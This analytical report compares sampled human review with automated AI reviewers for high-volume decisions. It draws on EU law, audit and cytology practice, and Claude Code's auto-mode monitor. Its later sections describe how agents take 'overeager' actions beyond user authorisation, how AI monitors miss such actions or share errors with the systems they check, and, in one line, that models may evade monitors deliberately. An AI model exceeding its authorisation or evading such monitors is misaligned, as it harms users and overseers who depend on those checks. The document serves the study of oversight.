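An organisation can automate the proof that oversight took place and still leave the oversight itself to a person. Contributors debated this difference on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform where posts express their writers' views, not the Commission's. Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*. Six months later, the hospital can show that she overrode it, but perhaps not what was on her screen, which version of the model she was using, or whether she could still have intervened.

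Another contributor, Remy Wehrung, replies that AI monitoring agents could capture all this automatically. He concludes that Article 14 may not require a human to perform every oversight activity. Mototsugu Shiraki objects that software can verify that someone took a step but can't supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them.

Wehrung is right that machines can keep the records, and good records would help inspectors. A logging tool in the benefits office could show that a caseworker spent 12.6 seconds on a claim and never opened the file. But that would be evidence that no real oversight took place. Even with a better logging tool, the office would still need a person with time to read the file.

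### Can the law keep the system off the market?

If nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system, the plainest reading of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that the provider may not sell it. The Act follows the model of EU product safety law, under which a product such as a lift must meet the essential requirements before it goes on the market, even if the manufacturer finds them too difficult to meet.

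Nannini and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents whose behaviour changes after sale. The provider of a high-risk system must first assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. This assessment can cover changes the provider foresaw and tested, such as an agent choosing among documented tools. But the agent may later build up memories that change how it works, or combine its tools in unexpected ways. If the provider can't detect and trace this drift, it can't tell whether the agent still behaves like the system it assessed, so it can't show that people can oversee the agent or that its accuracy, robustness and logging are still adequate. The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market.

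The paper presents this as current law, but the high-risk duties did not yet apply when it appeared in April 2026. The EU has since postponed them, and they still don't apply. Agents already on sale when the duties take effect may be exempt until their design changes significantly, and it's unclear whether drift would count as such a change. The argument is also the authors' own interpretation, and they note that the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

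Even once the duties apply, the ban would cover only agents whose drift cannot be traced. The paper describes how a provider could trace drift by keeping dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when it strays beyond set limits. A provider that managed this could sell its agent if it also met the other requirements. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can do this reliably yet, because tested methods for evaluating such agents barely exist.

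### Where EU law insists on a person

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out a technology partly because it could make human review ineffective. *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, concerned a directive under which airlines give passenger data to national authorities. Software compares the data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. When it flags a passenger, an official must review the match individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities act on it. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches.

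The Court held that the authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention. Such systems would threaten the individual review, and the Court excluded them rather than relax that review. They can also be so opaque that nobody can establish why the program flagged a passenger, which could deprive her of an effective remedy in court.

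The ruling concerns the mass surveillance of travellers, so it doesn't automatically apply to a benefits office. The review it requires was also feasible because officials had to check only the passengers the software flagged. This means that nobody reviews dangerous passengers whom the software misses.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, also requires human involvement in only a small share of cases. A platform may use software alone to remove a post. But if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt, but the rule has no exception for a large platform that receives more complaints than its staff can handle.

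The word "supervision" may allow software to sort the complaints and draft the replies, and it doesn't clearly require a qualified person to read every complaint in full. A platform with too many complaints can hire more staff, or set its software to remove fewer posts so that fewer users complain, but it can't let software alone decide the complaints.

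## Can people check a sample instead of every decision?

Sampled review, which means checking some decisions and drawing conclusions about the rest, is a good way to measure how often a system is wrong, but it gives individuals little protection. The benefits office can properly check 1,400 of its 40,000 daily decisions. If it picks them at random, it can estimate the software's error rate fairly precisely. But nobody looks at the other 38,600, so most of the people the software has wrongly refused still get refusal letters.

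### How sampled review works

The office first defines the population, the full set of decisions the sample has to represent. This is easy to get wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, explains that an auditor can't discover items missing from a company's books by sampling the items in them. Similarly, if the benefits software drops some applications as incomplete before deciding them, a sample of its decisions won't include those applications. The office should also sample whole claims instead of single steps, because later steps can hide an early mistake.

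The office then draws the sample, giving every decision some chance of selection. It should do this after the software has decided, so that nobody can give the chosen cases special care. If a file in the sample is missing, the office shouldn't just pick another one. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor considers whether counting the missing item as an error would change the conclusion and, if it would, looks for other evidence.

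Where possible, the reviewer decides the claim from the file before she sees the software's answer, to guard against automation bias. This may take longer than the six minutes the office allows for a check. When she and the software disagree, a second person should decide which is right, since reviewers also make mistakes. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong decisions in the sample, they'll find about 7 instead of 14, and the office will estimate its error rate at 0.5% instead of 1%. If they find every wrong decision but also wrongly reverse 1% of the correct ones, they'll count about 14 correct decisions as errors, and the estimate will be 2%.

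Finally, the office compares the result with a limit it set in advance. Suppose it investigates whenever reviewers find 25 or more wrong decisions in a day's sample. At the usual error rate, chance alone would set off this alarm on about one day in 200. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would go off on the first day about three times in four. To stop the mistakes as well as measure them, the office also has to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, such as by holding that day's letters, checking a larger sample or switching the software off.

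### What 1,400 checks can show

Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong and n the number that reviewers check. Each randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

When 1% of decisions are wrong, 299 checks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and 1,400 checks make it practically certain.

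The office also wants to know how far its estimate could be from the true rate. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.01 and n = 1,400, this comes to 0.0052, or about half a percentage point. If the reviewers find 14 wrong decisions, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.5%, or 200 to 600 wrong decisions a day. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

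The number of decisions hardly affects the margin of error. If the office made 400,000 decisions a day, a sample of 1,400 would measure the error rate about as well as before. But the chance that anyone looks at a particular claimant's case would fall from 3.5% to 0.35%.

If the reviewers find no errors, the margin formula gives zero, as if the software were perfect. A better method is to find the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. For an error rate p and n checks, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,400 checks the upper bound is about 0.21%, so even after a clean sample the software could be making 86 wrong decisions a day.

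If one of today's 40,000 decisions will cause a claimant to lose her home, a random sample has only a 3.5% chance of including it.

### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

The office can improve those odds for some people by using a stratified sample, which means dividing the decisions into groups and drawing a set number from each. Suppose 240 of the 8,000 daily refusals and 160 of the 32,000 daily approvals are wrong. The table shows what perfect reviewers would find on average.

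| How the office picks 1,400 cases | Wrong refusals found | Wrong approvals found | Chance of review for any one refusal | Margin on the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | 8 | 6 | 3.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 refusals and 400 approvals | 30 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.6 points |
| 1,400 refusals | 42 | 0 | 17.5% | None, because nobody checks approvals |

The mixed sample of 1,000 refusals and 400 approvals finds more than twice as many mistakes as the simple random one and measures the overall rate almost as well. But the office must weight the results by the size of each group, because the raw count of 32 errors in 1,400 cases would give an error rate of 2.3%, when the true rate is 1%.

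In a risk-weighted sample, each case's chance of selection rises with its estimated risk, so a refusal that might lead to eviction could be ten times as likely to be checked as an ordinary one. To estimate the overall error rate, the office divides each error it finds by that case's chance of selection, so an error in a case with a 10% chance counts as ten. This works only if every case has some chance of selection, because an office that checks only the cases it considers risky learns nothing about errors in the rest.

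The CDC, the US public health agency, explains in *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* that a focused review of a laboratory's cervical smears can identify problem areas, such as particular staff, but that only random rescreening can produce the laboratory's error rate. Studies in the CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* illustrate how much the results can differ. At one teaching laboratory, a second reader judged 0.2% of a random sample of 2,124 negative smears to be abnormal. A hospital re-examined 422 negative smears from the five years before patients had a confirmed high-grade lesion or cancer, and judged 25.8% of them abnormal. If the hospital took that figure as its general error rate, the rate would appear to be more than a hundred times the teaching laboratory's.

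### Why auditors stopped checking everything

Nineteenth-century auditors often tried to check every entry in a company's books. As companies grew, this became impractical, so auditors began testing samples instead. The PCAOB standard now treats sampling as well established. Under the standard, auditors can accept some uncertainty if the cost and time of examining everything justify it, given the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, they must examine all the data.

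Even in an ordinary audit, the auditor individually examines items that are too important to leave to chance, such as those where one mistake could make the accounts misleading, and samples the rest. The auditor then projects the errors in the sample onto all the items it was drawn from. In the standard's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item out of a thousand and finds overstatements of $3,000, which implies about $60,000 in total. If the projected total is close to the most the auditor can tolerate, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true total exceeding that limit is too high.

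This precedent supports sampling to judge whether the office's software works acceptably overall, but gives less support for leaving individual mistakes uncorrected. An auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole, and small errors in them may not matter to anyone. But a claimant who is wrongly refused still can't pay her rent, even if the office's overall error rate is tolerable.

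### What happened with cervical smears

Cervical smears are a closer comparison, because each error affects a particular person. A technician searches a slide for abnormal cells, and missing them can delay treatment for cancer or its precursors. Press coverage of poor laboratories in the 1980s contributed to a 1988 US law and to detailed rules on checking. Current federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require a senior specialist to confirm every smear that a technician reads as abnormal. A qualified reviewer must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases read as negative. The laboratory picks these cases at random, but must include some from patients at higher risk, and must complete the review before reporting their results.

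The laboratory must also act on what it learns. It sets each technician's maximum workload based partly on the 10% review, and reassesses that limit at least every six months. When a patient is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any negative smears it still has from her previous five years. A benefits office could copy both rules by letting its software decide fewer claims when the software's results worsen, and by reopening similar refusals when it discovers a serious mistake.

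But the 10% review finds few of the missed cases. Amaral, Santos and colleagues (2003), in *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade*, studied 2,750 smears that a Brazilian laboratory had read as negative. After the reviews, two specialists separately read every smear, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found 84 abnormal smears. The 10% sample contained only 12 of these, and its reviewers recognised six. The other 72, including five of the six high-grade lesions, were outside the sample.

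Amaral and colleagues also had experienced technicians look at all 2,750 smears for one minute each. This quick review found 62 of the 84, including every high-grade lesion, though about a third of the smears it flagged were false alarms. Most of the missed smears had only borderline changes, so the difference in serious cases is based on very few women. But *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) found the same pattern in a larger study of 6,135 smears. The 10% random review found 7 missed cases, a review of negative smears from higher-risk patients found 32, and a quick review of every smear before the normal reading found 132. The quick review took the same time as the risk-based review and twice as long as the random one, but it found about nine times as many missed cases per hour as the random review.

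These results suggest that briefly checking every case can protect people much better than thoroughly checking a few. The office's twenty reviewers couldn't spend a minute on each of the 40,000 decisions, but they could just about spend a minute on each of the 8,000 refusals. If they did as well as the Brazilian reviewers, they would find about 177 of the 240 wrong refusals.

They probably wouldn't do so well. Each would have to check 400 refusals a day, whereas the technicians in Amaral's study checked at most 40 smears a day, after two months' training. The technicians also had all the evidence on the slide, while a misread income may be visible only in a document that takes several minutes to find. One-minute checks could easily become the token review that regulators reject under the GDPR. The office would have to test the checks with known mistakes before relying on them.

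When reviewers miss errors, the first reading can look more accurate than it is. Gill (2012) gives an example in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a cell-screening consultant's comment to a US advisory committee. Suppose a laboratory's first reading catches 90% of abnormal smears and its reviewers catch half of the rest. Its apparent miss rate is about 5%. A laboratory whose first reading catches only 70% has the same apparent miss rate if its reviewers catch just one in eight of the rest. Gill proposes dividing the number of errors reviewers find by the share of errors they can find. He also notes that laboratories have little incentive to review well, because every mistake they find makes them look worse.

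To make that correction, the office has to know how good its reviewers are. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme, at least two laboratories tested their reviewers by mixing in slides known to be abnormal. Welsh laboratories also gave every negative smear a quick second look. Gill doubts that this quick review produces measurable and lasting improvement, but he cites only an earlier article of his own. Amaral and colleagues, however, compared quick review with an independent reading of every smear.

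### The Dayos case

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, uses sampling for some decisions and human approval for others. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, describes how the company replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an AI agent. Before switching it on, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

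- About 60% are low-risk and reversible, such as password resets and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, the user accepts it or objects, and no engineer takes part. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these actions every two weeks.
- About 30% are moderately risky, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must approve it first.
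- About 10% are high-risk and hard to reverse, such as security changes. The agent doesn't handle these.

This arrangement concentrates people's time where mistakes would do the most damage. It also has a built-in check, because an employee whose password reset fails will say so. Benefit claimants are a less reliable check, since someone who is overpaid may not notice or may not complain.

Dayos classes requests for access to a system as fully reversible, which is doubtful. The company can withdraw access that the agent wrongly granted, but audits are two weeks apart, and someone may have read a confidential file by then. The reviewer also sees the agent's own record of its reasoning and confidence, so the audit isn't blind. The design is sensible, but IMDA gives no sample size, error rate or threshold for action, so the case doesn't show how many mistakes the audits catch.

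### Cases that a sample will miss

A patient whose smear is misread usually has another chance to have the lesion found. The CDC calculates that a laboratory that misses 25% of lesions will miss the same lesion in three annual tests only 1.6% of the time, if its errors are independent. But software that misreads a claimant's payslip one month may well make the same mistake the next, and she could lose her home before anyone corrects it.

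The office can check every case where a mistake would be irreversible, as auditors do with their most important items. If 400 refusals a day could lead to eviction, six of the twenty reviewers could check them all. But the office has to identify those cases first. If the software picks them, it may misread a claimant's income as higher than it is, and so both refuse her claim and classify the refusal as safe. To catch such errors, the office also needs to check some of the supposedly safe cases at random.

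Holding refusal letters overnight also helps, because reviewers can correct the mistakes they find before anyone suffers from them. If the sample is unusually bad, the office can stop the whole day's batch. On an ordinary day, though, the wrong refusals outside the sample still go out the next morning.

Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose one decision in 10,000, or four a day, goes wrong in a particularly damaging way. A random sample of 1,400 has only about a 13% chance of including any of them. The office would need about 30,000 checks, or 22 working days, for a 95% chance of seeing the problem once. By then the software would have made nearly 90 such mistakes. If the office knows what the failure looks like, it can search for it directly, but random sampling is a slow way to discover a failure that nobody has anticipated.

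Results from a sample also apply only to the software that made those decisions and the claims it received at the time. Suppose an update causes the software to refuse 200 seasonal workers a day because it misreads their contracts. The overall error rate would rise from 1% to 1.5%, and the sample would contain about 21 wrong decisions instead of 14, still below the 25 that would trigger the alarm. But about seven of the 21 would have the same cause. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their number, and a reviewer who did so might notice the misread contracts on the first day. The office should also check more cases after every update and avoid averaging results from before and after it.

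Someone whose claim nobody checked can also object that it deserved human attention, even if the software decided it correctly. Sampling doesn't answer this objection. Under the GDPR, checking other people's claims doesn't count as human involvement in hers, so the office still needs a legal exception to let software alone decide her claim, and it must offer her a review on request.

Such reviews give a hearing to claimants who ask for one, but they find only some of the mistakes. If wrongly refused claimants ask at the earlier example's rate of one in twenty, only 12 of the 240 will ask. Even if half of them ask, the office will still miss 120 mistakes. It also can't use the requests to estimate its error rate, because the claimants who ask aren't a random sample of those it refused.

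The office could still fit all of these checks into its 1,400 a day: 400 for people who request a review, 400 for the refusals most likely to cause irreversible harm, and 600 for a random sample of all decisions. One day's random sample would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is large compared with an error rate of about 1%. Combining the samples from a five-day week would reduce the margin to about 0.4 points, as long as the software stayed the same.

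## Can an AI system do the checking?

An automated reviewer is software, often an AI model, that checks another system's decisions or actions and can block them or refer them to a person. It could look at all 40,000 of the benefits office's daily decisions before the letters go out, which twenty caseworkers can't do. Even a moderately good reviewer would point the caseworkers to far more mistakes than a random sample does. But it would miss some, and the office needs people to find out how many.

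An AI reviewer's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code is an AI agent from the company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default it used to ask the user to approve each command or file change, and many users got into the habit of clicking "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which another AI model takes over most of these approvals.

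The agent can read and search files without review, because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect those edits later. The reviewer checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

For each of these actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the removed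 material, the reviewer did worse on a test set of unauthorised actions.

The reviewer then compares the action with more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside or switching off logs. It also checks whether any listed exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgment rather than giving a numerical score, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the answer is "block", the reviewer goes over the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

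Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate working copies of the code), and the agent prepares to delete branches from a shared server. The reviewer blocks this because the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no one is available to ask, it shuts down.

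This escalation rule helps when an agent keeps attempting actions that the reviewer recognises as dangerous. Only blocks count towards the limit, so a dangerous action that the reviewer allows does not trigger escalation.

### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the whole process. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' sessions. It let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised.

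The quick judgment alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The slower review removed most of the false alarms, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the quick judgment had caught.

The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude any dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

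Few users seem to review permission requests carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command in a long series.

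To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding session with the agent, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

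People also added little to what the reviewer caught. They blocked six of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic makes and sells the product, and it ran this study itself. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. An official who is held responsible for refusing a benefit may take more care. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

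For this experiment, Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the software blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that an automated reviewer beats people who approve requests out of habit, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with a caseworker who has six minutes to read a file.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

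On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps in an update dated 22 October. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### An automated reviewer in the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office buys an AI reviewer that catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. Of the day's 400 wrong decisions, it flags 360 and misses 40. It also flags 792 of the 39,600 correct decisions. The caseworkers have time to check all 1,152 flagged cases properly, and they can hold each letter until they have checked the case. If they make no mistakes, they correct 360 wrong decisions a day, compared with about 14 if they checked a random sample of 1,400.

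The table compares this reviewer with three others. Two of them have the error rates from Anthropic's March tests, though a reviewer of benefit claims would have different ones. The last has the same false positive rate as the office's reviewer but catches only half the mistakes.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Total for people to check | Wrong decisions missed |
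|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 360 | 792 | 1,152 | 40 |
| Auto mode's quick judgment alone | 374 | 3,366 | 3,740 | 26 |
| Auto mode's full process | 332 | 158 | 490 | 68 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 2% | 200 | 792 | 992 | 200 |

The quick judgment misses the fewest mistakes, but it flags far more cases than the office can handle. If the caseworkers checked 1,400 of the 3,740 flagged cases at random, they would find only about 140 wrong decisions, fewer than with the reviewer that catches half. An office has to choose its reviewer's settings to fit the number of people who can follow up.

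With the 90% reviewer, the caseworkers have time for 248 more checks a day, which they should spend on cases it didn't flag. About one in 970 of those cases is wrong. The office therefore needs about 2,900 random checks, or 12 working days, for a 95% chance of finding even one of the reviewer's misses. By then the reviewer will have missed about 480 wrong cases.

Because more than two-thirds of flagged decisions are correct, the caseworkers may also fall into the habit of dismissing the flags. The office could guard against this by mixing the 248 unflagged cases with the flagged ones and hiding which were flagged until a caseworker has made her decision.

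Legally, the AI reviewer is still only a tool that the caseworkers use. The 38,600 claimants whose cases no person looks at therefore get solely automated decisions under the GDPR, even though two pieces of software considered each claim.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can take over part of a check comes from a randomised trial of mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram, but there aren't enough radiologists. The MASAI trial assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

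Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI group needed 44.2% less reading work, and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the other.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the new method misses, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether the AI group's rate was no more than 20% above the standard group's, and found that it was. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and screening without it caught 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5%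 of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports these results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". This slightly overstates the result for interval cancers, because the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial also didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer, so it's unclear how much the additional detections help patients.

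The trial's main limitation for the benefits office is that a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial supports dropping the second reader when the software rates the risk as low, but the office can't provide even one reader per case. Sánchez also describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist's reading. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Those rates met the targets agreed with the US regulator, though the system still missed about one case in eight.

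Sánchez warns that software can mislead the people who work with it. In smaller studies, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and even physicians trained in AI followed its mistakes. This is another reason to hide the automated reviewer's verdict from caseworkers at first.

### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also uses AI in a check that a regulator requires, but it has published much less evidence. A 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires the company to carry out a "privacy review" of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, according to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*. Meta must also document these reviews and share them with its chief executive and an outside assessor, according to an FTC fact sheet.

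Staff used to do almost all of Meta's risk reviews, and they had to approve every update before it went out to users. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would usually give an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

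Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits the automated ones. But the documents show it was considering automation in areas such as risks to young people and violent content. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations", and the company said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In October 2025, though, Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that staff were told "we don't need as many roles" because automation had improved.

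Meta later described people as more involved than the documents suggested. Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it. He also says that the goal is for manual processes to be the fallback.

Protti says the results are clear, but he gives no error rates. EPIC, a US privacy group, argues that AI cannot accurately assess such risks. To settle this, experts could review a random sample of the projects the AI passed, without seeing its verdict, and Meta could publish how often they disagreed with the AI. Meta's audits may already have produced similar figures.

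Another problem is that Meta's reviewer reportedly relies on a questionnaire from the team that wants to launch the product. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments became box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. For a similar reason, Anthropic hides the agent's account of itself from its reviewer.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

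An automated reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If the benefits software misreads a payslip with an unusual layout, a reviewer built on a similar model may well misread it too. Such correlated errors could reduce the share of mistakes the office's reviewer catches from 90% to 50%, so it would miss 200 wrong decisions a day instead of 40.

The office might not notice this from the reviewer's overall accuracy. At a 90% catch rate, the reviewer misjudges 832 of the 40,000 decisions, counting both misses and false alarms, so it is right 97.9% of the time. At a 50% catch rate, it lets through five times as many mistakes, but it misjudges only 992 decisions in total and is still right 97.5% of the time.

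Two studies measured how alike the mistakes of AI models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. They therefore measured agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than this, and 1 is the maximum. If chance agreement is 82% and two models agree on 91% of questions, the score is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each possible answer.

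Goel and colleagues studied 130 models that had answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

The researchers also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for real differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

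*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

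The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how much models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. But for the benefits office it doesn't matter much why two systems make the same mistake, since the claimant gets the wrong letter either way.

A bigger limitation is that neither study measured how many mistakes a reviewer misses in practice, so the drop from 90% to 50% is still an invented figure. Goel and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and point out that their findings are correlational. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to office work, and found correlated errors there too. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies. If the trend has continued, today's reviewers share even more mistakes with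 the systems they check.

Capable models may also learn to evade monitors on purpose, which would make a reviewer's past results a poor guide.

### Different models, planted mistakes and human audits

Buying the reviewer from a different company helps, but probably not very much. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

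Adding a second reviewer has a similar problem. If each reviewer independently caught 90% of mistakes, together they would miss only four a day. But if each also independently flagged 2% of correct decisions, they would send 1,964 cases a day to caseworkers who can check 1,400. If the second reviewer tended to miss the same mistakes as the first, it would add false alarms but catch few additional mistakes.

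Giving the reviewer different information may help more. A reviewer that reads the same payslip as the benefits software can misread it in the same way, but one that compares the income figure with tax records is more likely to catch the mistake. The check may not need AI. A simple rule that flags any claimant whose recorded income has doubled in a month would identify some one-off payments that the software treated as regular income.

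The office can test any reviewer it chooses by planting mistakes. If it mixes in 100 claims with known errors, a reviewer that catches 90% of errors should flag about 90 of them, and one that catches half should flag about 50. The office would notice a difference that large right away, without its caseworkers having to look for the errors.

Anthropic tested auto mode in a comparable way. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some that got through. Anthropic then changed the reviewer, and Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Apollo had kept secret. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss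 rate on real work.

Tests with planted mistakes cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data but 17% of the real overeager actions. These are different kinds of action, so the gap may have other causes, but an office shouldn't assume that its software's real mistakes are as easy to catch as the ones its staff make up. It should build its test cases partly from real mistakes that claimants and caseworkers have found.

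Human audits can find mistakes nobody thought to plant. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing an AI judge with known correct answers for each model it judges, and the office's 248 daily checks of unflagged cases could supply some of those answers. These checks take a while to find a good reviewer's occasional misses, but they would reveal a bad reviewer much sooner. If the catch rate fell to 50%, caseworkers would have fewer flagged cases to handle and could check 408 unflagged cases a day. They would then expect to find about ten misses in a five-day week, instead of about one.

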